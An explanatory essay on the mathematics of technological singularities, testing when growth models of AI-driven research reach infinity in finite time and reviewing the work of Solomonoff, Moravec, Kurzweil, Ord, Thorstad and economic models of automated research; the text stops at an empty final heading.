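# Why Progress Is Unlikely to Reach a Literal Mathematical Singularity

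## What a mathematical singularity in progress would mean

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a finite value. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, because 1/x grows past every finite number as x shrinks towards zero. In some models of technological progress, a quantity such as computing speed, economic output or the capability of AI systems stops having a finite value at a definite date.

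Most of these models are based on a feedback loop. Better technology helps people make still better technology, and AI systems that can do AI research might help build better AI systems, which would help build the next ones. The AI version of this loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo humans at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Good didn't express the idea as an equation, but later writers did, and some of their equations go to infinity.

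Progress is unlikely to become infinite, but even with a finite limit, it could become too fast for people to follow.

### Level, speed and doubling time

A model of progress tracks a quantity called the *level*, written A. A *derivative* is a rate of change. The first derivative of A is its speed, the amount by which A rises per year; the second is the rate at which that speed changes, and so on. The *growth rate* is the speed divided by the level, given as a percentage per year. The *doubling time* is how long A takes to double, and it gets shorter as the growth rate rises. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), computer scientist Ed Felten gives the examples of a bank account that grows by 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year, which doubles in about 23.

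The table follows three quantities that start at the same level, 1, and at the same speed, a quarter of a unit per year.

| | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level after t years | 1 + t/4 | e^(t/4) | 4/(4 − t) |
| Speed | ¼ | A/4 | A²/4 |
| Growth rate | falls | stays at 25% a year, compounding continuously | rises without bound |
| Doubling time | lengthens from 4 years | stays at 2.8 years | shrinks: 2 years, 1 year, ½ year … |
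| Level after 2 years | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Level after 3½ years | 1.88 | 2.40 | 8 |
| Level after 4 years | 2 | 2.72 | no finite value |

All three columns solve the equation dA/dt = kA^p, with k set to ¼. The *feedback exponent* p measures how strongly the level affects its own speed of growth, and it is 0 for the linear column, 1 for the exponential and 2 for the hyperbolic. Only the hyperbolic column has a singularity in the strict sense, a finite date before which the level exceeds every finite value. Exponential growth also passes every finite value eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. After two years, halfway to the singularity, the exponential has reached 1.65 and the hyperbola 2, a gap that a rough measure of progress could easily hide.

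### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The doubling times in the hyperbolic column come from a well-known argument about AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of recursive self-improvement, presents it as a toy model and credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while researchers work at human pace, and that AI systems running on those same computers then take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. It also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on:

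2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After n doublings, 4/2^n years remain. After ten, speed has risen 1,024-fold and about a day and a half remains. After twenty, speed has risen about a millionfold and two minutes remain. After thirty, about an eighth of a second remains, and the next doubling, including all its design, manufacture and installation, has to fit into half of that. Every step is finite, and speed becomes infinite only because infinitely many steps happen before a fixed date. This is why the time needed for each pass through the loop matters so much.

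Chalmers's philosophical analysis *The Singularity* (2010) quotes a 1996 version of the idea by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later marked the article obsolete. In it, speed doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years of work measured at the machines' accelerated speed. Chalmers then supposes that each generation of machines is also 10% more intelligent than the last. Speed and intelligence now both pass every finite level within four years, but two minutes before the end, speed has risen a millionfold while intelligence is still less than seven times its starting value. Almost all of the growth in intelligence therefore happens in the last moments, when the assumptions are least believable. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the series from continuing forever, but holds that the argument still gives some reason to expect speed and intelligence to approach those limits.

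Solomonoff's own paper has no such series. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote two linked equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers, on a scale where R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Then

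dc/dt = Rx  and  d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c.

The constant makes x double every four years when c is 1, and every two years when c is 2. Eliminating x leaves dc/dt = 0.0867(c² − 1) + R. As in the table, the squared term makes c reach infinity in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Direct integration gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.

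Solomonoff did not believe that progress would become infinite, because infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down as the point approaches. The doubtful assumption here was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. Past falls had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and the expectation that more would be discovered rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past". Solomonoff instead forecast a community that grows at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. Even this finite growth is alarming, and Solomonoff compared it to a century of inventions, from relativity to the digital computer, arriving in a single year.

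### What people mean by the word

Most people who write about a technological singularity do not mean infinite progress. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature, including accelerating change of any kind, the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to new forms of organisation, and the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth begins to slow. The last meaning on the list is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, consider plausible.

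Writers in this field have used "singularity" in looser senses from the start. Stanislaw Ulam, recalling in 1958 a conversation with John von Neumann, wrote that accelerating progress gives "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, popularized the word, using it to mean a limit on foresight. The essay describes science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations soon ended in the unknowable. Such a limit does not depend on progress following a particular curve. In Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, the hardware trend behind the scenario is ordinary exponential growth that continues long enough to produce humanity's successors.

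Chalmers distinguishes a "very strict" sense of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, from the core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it ends in an infinity. Critics also dispute finite claims. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), for example, argues against the claim that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Even Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the word, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. Ord quotes him doubting that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

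An argument that progress cannot become infinite therefore does not refute most of what people call the singularity. Sandberg complains that the name leads readers to assume the idea must involve a mathematical singularity and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

### Who defends the literal sense, and who doubts it

There is still a case for keeping the literal definition. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, separates a weak singularity, at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, at which it approaches infinity in finite time. Dating the weak singularity requires agreement on a measure of intelligence and on the human score. The strong one requires no agreed threshold, since a level that goes to infinity passes all of them. Kendiukhov adds that an equation with a blow-up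 can describe growth accurately over a limited interval, that the blow-up date can signal a change of regime, and that some regimes of extreme acceleration cannot be modeled without one. None of this requires the infinity to be real. Kendiukhov grants that physical limits exclude it, but sets those limits aside as extremely distant.

The model has two stages. While humans do the engineering, A grows exponentially. Kendiukhov measures this by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months. Once AI matches the human engineers, it replaces them, and A then grows at a rate proportional to A². If human intelligence starts at 100 times that of machines, AI catches up after about 10 years and A becomes infinite about 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the starting gap shifts that date by less than five years.

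This looks robust, but only conditionally. The definition settles what would count as a singularity, but the date depends on the law of growth after the crossing, a period for which nobody can yet have data. Kendiukhov shows that replacing A² with A ln A in that law removes the singularity. Growth still overtakes every exponential, which also weakens the claim that extreme acceleration needs a blow-up.

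The point about limited intervals is stronger. Exponential models of populations eventually fail, when food or space runs out, but nobody discards them for it. Ord argues that a hyperbola shouldn't be discarded either, since it may fit for only a short time and yet cover a huge range of levels in that time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes the infinity will actually happen, and takes the blow-up date as a sign that something the model omits has to take over some time before then.

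*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might develop beyond human level, takes much the same view. It notes that people now use "Singularity" for any rapid take-off, including exponential growth, which contains no singularity. It accepts that recursive self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, but says that in finite systems frictions typically slow growth long before the infinite date, producing an S-curve. It adds that it is unknown where those frictions will begin for automated AI research. That uncertainty matters more to a forecaster than the infinity does, because an S-curve can flatten just above the present level or a millionfold higher.

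Felten doubts that progress will reach a literal singularity, which would require the doubling time to fall to zero. Growth would have to be *super-exponential*, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential. Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, holds that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially, and points out that ordinary super-exponential growth would not be enough anyway. In a comment below the CITP article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that almost every measure of human output has grown super-exponentially over the long run. Population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%.

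The historical record supports Christiano more than Felten, whose "virtually nothing" is too sweeping. The conclusion still holds, because rising growth rates do not by themselves lead to an infinity, and Christiano doesn't expect one either. The open question between them is whether the economy can reach growth of 10% or 100% a year before it meets its limits. Christiano thinks most people would be content to call such growth a singularity.

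Philosophical critics argue that the ambiguity of the word "singularity" creates a trilemma. If the word is literal, it refers to an artefact of the mathematics, like the infinite speed that a simple formula gives for water at the exact centre of a drain. If it is a metaphor for runaway technological growth, the historical data cannot establish the claim, because they fit an S-curve that levels off as well as they fit a continuing exponential. If it is neither, predictions of a singularity are meaningless and researchers should drop the word. The first horn is sound, though the drain formula remains useful away from the centre. The second is less conclusive than it seems, because a forecaster can name a finite threshold, such as the orders of magnitude in Thorstad's definition. The claim is then neither an infinity nor a metaphor, and it must be judged on the evidence about that threshold.

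### Questions for a forecast with an infinite date

1. Does the equation reach infinity at a finite date at all, or does it only grow very fast?
2. What would the speed, the change of speed and every higher derivative have to do on the way there?
3. How long does one trip round the feedback loop take, and can that time shrink towards zero?
4. Which physical limit does the equation leave out, and at what level would growth meet it?
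5. Does the infinity belong to the thing in the world, or only to the scale that measures it?
6. How firmly do past data fix the date, given that a curve which researchers fitted to world population in 1960 ran to infinity in November 2026?
7. If growth stays finite, how short can the doubling time still become, compared with the time that a particular person or institution needs to respond?

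## Testing whether a growth equation reaches infinity

Early growth seldom shows whether a curve will reach infinity, so a reader has to test the equation behind it. The power law dA/dt = kA^p, which appears in many models, is the easiest to test because it has an exact solution.

### Solving the power law

Start by collecting everything that contains A on one side:

A^(−p) dA = k dt.

Let A₀ be the level at the start. Integrating both sides from the start to time t gives, for any p other than 1,

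(A^(1−p) − A₀^(1−p)) / (1 − p) = kt.

When p is below 1, this rearranges to A = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p)). The bracket grows steadily, so A is finite at every date. With p = ½, for instance, A ends up growing as the square of time. When p is exactly 1, the integral is a logarithm and the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt). When p is above 1, a minus sign appears:

A = [A₀^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1)).

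Now the bracket shrinks, and A becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)).

If the starting level is 1 and k = ¼, A at first grows by 25% a year. With p = 2, the formula has A reaching infinity after 4 years, as in the hyperbolic column of the earlier table. With p = 1.1, it takes 40 years, and the level after t years is (40/(40 − t))^10. After four years that level is 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the plain exponential. After 20 years it is 1,024, compared with 148, and after 36 years it is ten billion, compared with about 8,100.

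A lower exponent p delays the date when the equation reaches infinity, but more of the growth happens well before that date. When a tenth of the time remains, a quantity with p = 2 has grown tenfold, while one with p = 1.1 has grown ten-billionfold. A quantity forecast to grow with p just above 1 would therefore reach almost any physical limit years before the date when the equation makes it infinite.

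Because kA₀^(p−1) is the starting growth rate, t* equals 1 divided by the product of (p − 1) and that rate. If the starting rate is 25% a year, t* is 80 years for p = 1.05 and 400 years for p = 1.01. When p is just above 1, an error of a few hundredths in p moves the date by decades.

The solution can also be used in reverse, to find the exponent that a forecast implies. Thorstad cites a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Under a power law, the first doubling takes a fraction 1 − 2^(1−p) of the whole time to infinity. Setting this equal to 7.5/18 gives p ≈ 1.78, which also puts the thousandfold point at 17.9 months. For the forecast to hold, each doubling of intelligence would have to make improvement about 3.4 times as fast, without end.

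Forecasters seldom know the exact growth law, but an inequality can be enough to tell whether A becomes infinite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if the speed of A is always at least aA^p, for some positive a and some p above 1, then A becomes infinite no later than A₀^(1−p)/(a(p−1)). If the speed is instead at most a bounded multiple of A^p, with p at most 1, A can't become infinite in finite time. The paper's definition of a singularity is wider than the one used so far, because it also covers a curve whose slope becomes infinite while its level stays finite. For example, the curve A = 2 − √(1 − t) becomes vertical at t = 1, where its level is only 2.

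### Adding up the time each gain takes

For a general equation dA/dt = f(A), Ord derives the test by adding up times. At level A, progress moves at speed f(A), so a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from A₀ all the way to infinity is the sum of these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If the integral is finite, A has a singularity at t*. If it diverges, A eventually passes every level but never becomes infinite. This test is Osgood's criterion, and it also requires f(A) to be positive at every level from A₀ up, since growth stops wherever f falls to zero.

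Growth slightly faster than exponential may or may not reach infinity in finite time. For f(A) = kA ln A, where ln is the natural logarithm, substituting u = ln A and du = dA/A turns the integral into (1/k)∫ du/u, which is (1/k) ln u. This grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so there is no singularity. If the logarithm is squared, giving f(A) = kA(ln A)², the integral becomes (1/k)∫ du/u², which has the finite value 1/(k ln A₀), so there is a singularity.

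The table compares these two laws with four power laws, using k = ¼ throughout. The logarithmic rows start at A = e, about 2.72, because ln 1 is zero and growth could not begin from 1. The other rows start at A = 1.

| Speed of A | Level after t years | First four doublings, in years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼√A | (1 + t/8)² | 3.3, 4.7, 6.6, 9.4 | never |
| ¼A | e^(t/4) | 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 | never |
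| ¼A ln A | e^(e^(t/4)) | 2.1, 1.4, 1.0, 0.8 | never |
| ¼A(ln A)² | e^(4/(4 − t)) | 1.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 4 years |
| ¼A^1.1 | (40/(40 − t))^10 | 2.7, 2.5, 2.3, 2.2 | 40 years |
| ¼A² | 4/(4 − t) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |

The law A ln A gives double-exponential growth, an exponential inside an exponential. After 40 years the level has more than 9,500 digits but is still finite. Early doublings under this law shorten much faster than those under A^1.1, which does have a singularity. A ln A is larger than A^1.1 at every level from about 3 to about 3 quadrillion, so the law without a singularity produces faster progress throughout that range.

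Measuring the feedback directly doesn't remove the difficulty. Economists measure it with an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. For a power law, the elasticity of speed with respect to level is p. For A ln A it is 1 + 1/ln A, which is above 1 at every level and equals 1.1 when A is about 22,000. Somebody who measured 1.1 there could not tell whether growth followed A ln A or a power law with p = 1.1. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm a singularity nor rule one out, because faster growth at some levels can offset slow growth at others. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a trend in the elasticity as further evidence.

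This weakens one proposal by Jafari and colleagues, that operators should log capability and resources and watch the slope between them for signs of a runaway. A slope above 1 is a reason for concern but doesn't establish a blow-up. Their other proposal, to use power caps and throttles to hold f(A) low enough for the integral to diverge, has a firmer basis, because a cap limits f even at levels nobody has observed, as long as people keep it in force.

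### Moravec's infinity and Kurzweil's double exponential

The roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil ended up on opposite sides of this narrow boundary. In papers from 1999 and 2003, Moravec refined Solomonoff's idea that machines take over speeding up their successors. According to Ord, Moravec found that the argument works even if computing speed grows quadratically rather than exponentially from one generation to the next, but not if it grows linearly.

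Suppose the first generation of machines needs one year to design its successor, and each later generation does the same amount of design work at its own speed. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the design times in years are 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, and their sum grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, the design times are 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which add up to about 1.64 years, so infinitely many generations would fit into that time. Moravec located the threshold between these cases at a speed-up slightly greater than n log n log log n and so on, the same chain of logarithms that separates finite from infinite integrals. Modest gains per generation are therefore enough to produce Moravec's singularity, but only if design times can shrink towards zero.

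In a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil replied that dA/dt = kA log A was more plausible than growth proportional to a power of A above 1, partly because it avoids the infinity. He also believed that double-exponential growth was already visible in the long-run record of technology. The formula has a natural interpretation: if each of A researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another, their joint output is proportional to A log A.

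Avoiding an infinity is a weak reason to choose the A log A law, since a power law that stops holding at some high level avoids one too. The argument that researchers learn from each other is stronger, but it requires the number of researchers to enter the equation with an exponent of exactly 1. If the exponent is 0.99, growth eventually becomes slower than exponential, and if it is 1.01, the singularity returns. Ord considers A log A growth a real possibility within a narrow range, and notes that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth outside it.

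### How economists get an exponent above 1

Several recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplication, since people working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The positive exponent β describes ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by about 1.3 unless more researchers join.

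With a fixed number of researchers, the feedback exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed past exponential growth to a growing population of researchers.

AI changes L. Suppose that AI systems can do all the research, and let A now stand for their computational efficiency, meaning the amount of research labour that a unit of computing power supplies. With computing power C, the labour force is L = CA. Substituting this gives

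dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays constant, this is the power law again, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity whenever λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, p is 1.2, and growth that starts at 25% a year becomes infinite after 20 years. Because the quantity that becomes infinite is the amount of AI labour, Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says that a model of exploding intelligence is still missing.

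The symbol r means different things in this literature. Ord uses it for the feedback exponent p, while Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in an influential 2025 analysis of whether automated research would cause a software intelligence explosion, use it for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities have a threshold of 1, but their values differ, because p = 1 + β(r − 1) when r is the ratio. In the example above, the ratio is 1.5 and p is 1.2. Using 1.5 as p in the blow-up formula would give 8 years instead of 20.

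Researchers prefer the ratio λ/β because they can estimate it from history. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when technology grows at a steady rate, this ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio alone doesn't give the date of the blow-up, which also depends on β.

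### Whether diminishing returns settle the matter

Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement relies heavily on β. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones for later. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. He also argues that even a mild decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles.

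The usual reply is that the economists' equation already accounts for diminishing returns. Progress can accelerate even if each doubling is harder than the last, provided that the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad grants that many defenders build diminishing returns into their models. The dispute is then about who must provide the evidence, and Thorstad places that burden on those who predict growth over many orders of magnitude.

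Thorstad cites the semiconductor industry for its declining returns, but in this case diminishing returns alone would not have prevented a singularity. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, so keeping up that pace took about eighteen times the research effort, or a little over four doublings. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in the same period. The ratio λ/β is therefore about 5, far above the threshold. Transistor growth still did not explode, because more transistors did not automatically bring more chip designers, factories and money, so the doubtful step here is whether the loop can close.

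Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If an AI system's contribution to research likewise rose only with the logarithm of A, L^λ in Jones's equation would become (ln A)^λ, and the effect of any positive β would eventually outweigh it. The labour model avoids this problem because it treats doubled efficiency as twice as many researchers of the same ability, but this works only if more researchers can substitute for better ones.

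A single observation cannot show whether growth reaches infinity, because the blow-up integral depends on returns at every level up to infinity. Chalmers defends the thesis that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and offers Alan Turing as evidence. He argues that a small difference between Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad rightly objects that this is one point on a curve, taken from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. A stretch of diminishing returns is also too limited to prove that returns stay low.

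### Work that AI cannot do

Tadepalli (2026) begins *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* with the question of whether many researchers can replace a better one. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and turns to a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which divides work into tasks machines can do and tasks they can't.

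The tasks depend on one another, so the slow ones hold back the rest. Thorstad, who credits the point to the same three economists, gives a simple case: if nine-tenths of the component processes of an algorithm can run faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. In Tadepalli's version, L human researchers work alongside AI systems that can do a share α of the tasks. Even with unlimited computing power, research output cannot exceed

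L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far abundant work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, as in Thorstad's example, research output is limited to ten times what the humans could produce alone. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times. Because the limit is finite in both cases, L^λ in Jones's equation stops growing as research output approaches it. The feedback exponent then falls back to 1 − β and the equation no longer produces a singularity, though a large burst of progress may come first.

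The share α need not be fixed, however. Tadepalli lets the human share of tasks shrink steadily as technology improves, without ever reaching zero, and finds that a singularity is still possible under two conditions. *Efficiency returns* must exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the supply of AI labour. *Capability returns* must also exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of effort more than doubles the limit in the formula above. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do limit how much the extra AI labour can contribute. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. A human bottleneck therefore prevents the singularity if the human share of tasks stays fixed or shrinks too slowly.

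Coordination can be scarce as well. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double it within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Standard models ignore this constraint and assume that any number of researchers can work usefully at once. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, adds a stock of "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up research and combining the results. In his model, whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools, limits the pace of research.

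If the tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard result still holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise forever. In a simple version using the notation above, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises as A^φ, with φ below 1. The feedback exponent is then 1 + λφ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, it falls from 1.2 to 1.08 when φ is 0.8, and to exactly 1 when φ is two-thirds. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but points out that hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast these tools improve.

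### What the measurements give

Tadepalli estimates both kinds of returns from recent AI progress, holding computing power and human labour fixed. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency returns (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability returns (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate relies on measurements by the evaluation nonprofit METR, which found that the length of tasks leading AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. Both central estimates are above 1, but both ranges extend well below it.

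When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their ranges, 49% of the draws met both conditions. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of them. No draws exploded in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% did in the fifth with the fastest. The 49% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of that rate for AI software as a whole, 3.5-fold and tenfold improvement per year. For the same growth in research effort, the higher estimate gives a ratio 1.8 times as large, enough to move a value of 1.07 across the threshold.

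Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself without more people or computing power, each point would have to raise productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers gives about 9% since coding agents appeared. That figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future.

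Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration by an elasticity above 1 at the present level, but they expect elasticities to change, so crossing that threshold would not establish a singularity. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use compute, and AI improves only one of them. As that process needs less compute, the other comes to account for nearly all of the total, and further gains on the first hardly matter. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which looks like the start of an explosion but fades unless AI begins to improve the other process too.

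### Loops through chips and money

All these estimates concern software. AI can also improve chip designs, help build more chips and earn money that pays for further research, and a singularity in one equation may depend on several others. Let S be the level of software and H the level of chip technology, both starting at 1, and suppose that

dS/dt = ¼ S^0.8 H^0.3  and  dH/dt = ¼ H^0.8 S^0.3.

Each level on its own has an exponent of 0.8 and can't sustain even exponential growth. But S and H rise together, so S can replace H in the first equation. That equation becomes dS/dt = ¼S^1.1, and S reaches infinity in 40 years.

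*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to a network of any number of sectors. Growth becomes explosive if the technological loops between sectors and the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, together overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues explain the criterion using a table of elasticities, which shows how strongly each level affects the speed of every level. The table's *dominant eigenvalue*, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, must exceed 1 for growth to be explosive. For the two equations above, the table has rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8), and its dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, the same as the exponent.

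Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation elsewhere, it produced a singularity within six years. The 5% matters because even weak links between sectors add to a feedback loop that is already near its threshold of 1. The result is therefore fragile, since slightly weaker links could leave the total below that threshold. In the simulation, the singularity still occurs despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough, which is close to Tadepalli's requirement that capability keep pace.

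Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, and gives higher chances for the physical loops, at 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are the opinions of a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, based on arguments it describes as qualitative. The estimates concern acceleration, which can continue for a long time under a law such as A ln A without ever reaching infinity.

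## What every derivative must do before a blow-up

If A becomes infinite at a finite date T, then its speed, its acceleration and every higher derivative must exceed any given finite value at some time before T. A lasting upper limit on any one of these derivatives therefore rules out the singularity.

### Why one capped derivative is enough

If A never rises faster than M units a year, it can gain at most Mτ in the τ years left until T, so it stays finite. If the limit M applies to A's acceleration instead, its speed can gain at most Mτ in that time. The speed then stays bounded, so A stays finite too.

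The argument works from any order. If the nth derivative stays below M until T, integrating once puts a bound on the derivative one order lower, integrating again puts a bound on the next, and after n integrations

A ≤ A₀ + A₀′τ + A₀″τ²/2 + … + Mτⁿ/n!

Here A₀, A₀′ and A₀″ are the starting level, speed and acceleration, all assumed to be positive, and n! is the product 1 × 2 × … × n. Every term is finite, so A can't be infinite at T. For example, the hyperbola from the earlier tables starts at level 1 with a speed of ¼ and becomes infinite after four years. If the acceleration were capped at 100 units per year per year, the level after four years would be at most 1 + 1 + 800 = 802.

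*Mean value theorem*, a section of an online analysis textbook, sets the one-step version as an exercise: a differentiable function that is unbounded on a bounded interval has an unbounded derivative. This follows from the mean value theorem, which implies that a car's average speed between two cameras is a speed it actually reached on the way. If A passes every finite level before T, its average speed from today also passes every finite value, and so must its actual speed. The textbook notes that the interval has to be bounded. Given unlimited time, a quantity that gains one unit a year passes every level without speeding up.

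The limit has to last until T, because lifting it earlier only postpones the singularity. It can change over time. Jafari and colleagues prove a version that allows this, and a speed limit that doubled every year would satisfy it. A limit that loosens as A rises is less dependable, and one proportional to A² would not rule out a singularity.

According to Ord, growth becomes linear once it reaches a maximum speed, and exponential once it reaches a maximum growth rate. Ord lists a limit on how much capability may increase per month as one possible restriction on recursive self-improvement. Growth under such a limit could still be enormous. At 10% a month, A rises about 93,000-fold in ten years.

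### The derivatives of 1/(T − t)

The curve A = 1/(T − t) solves dA/dt = A². Its nth derivative is n!/(T − t)^(n+1), which gives these values as T approaches:

| Time left | Level | Speed | Second derivative | Third derivative | Fourth derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| 0.1 years (5 weeks) | 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 60,000 | 2.4 million |
| 0.01 years (3.7 days) | 100 | 10,000 | 2 million | 600 million | 240 billion |

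Each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold, the level rises 10-fold, the speed 100-fold and the fourth derivative 100,000-fold.

The formula also shows how much capping a derivative would change. If A follows this curve up to some level L and its speed then stops rising, A reaches 2L at the date T. If the acceleration stops rising instead, A reaches 3L, and if the nth derivative does, A reaches (n + 1)L, because the level and each of the n derivatives contribute exactly L. With 3.7 days left and the level at 100, holding the fourth derivative constant would leave A at 500 on the day the equation makes it infinite. The rest of the growth comes from the fifth and higher derivatives, which nobody could estimate from noisy data.

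A singularity requires the derivatives to be unbounded, but in general they don't have to rise steadily. The curve

A = 1/(T − t) + sin(1/(T − t))

never falls, and it becomes infinite at T. Yet over its last year the speed drops to zero infinitely often, first with 0.32 years left, then with 0.11, then with 0.06. Between these stops it reaches higher and higher peaks. A pause in progress is therefore not a refutation of a forecast with a singularity, although it does count against the smooth curves that forecasters usually draw.

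Those smooth curves mostly come from the power law dA/dt = kA^p with p above 1, which makes every derivative positive and increasing until the blow-up. Differentiating repeatedly shows that the nth derivative is a positive constant times A^(1+n(p−1)). With p = 2, a tenfold rise in A multiplies the fourth derivative by 100,000, as in the table. With p = 1.1, it multiplies it by only 25, compared with 10 for an exponential. So when p is only slightly above 1, even the higher derivatives give a forecaster little early sign of whether a curve is exponential or will blow up.

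### Growth at every order without a singularity

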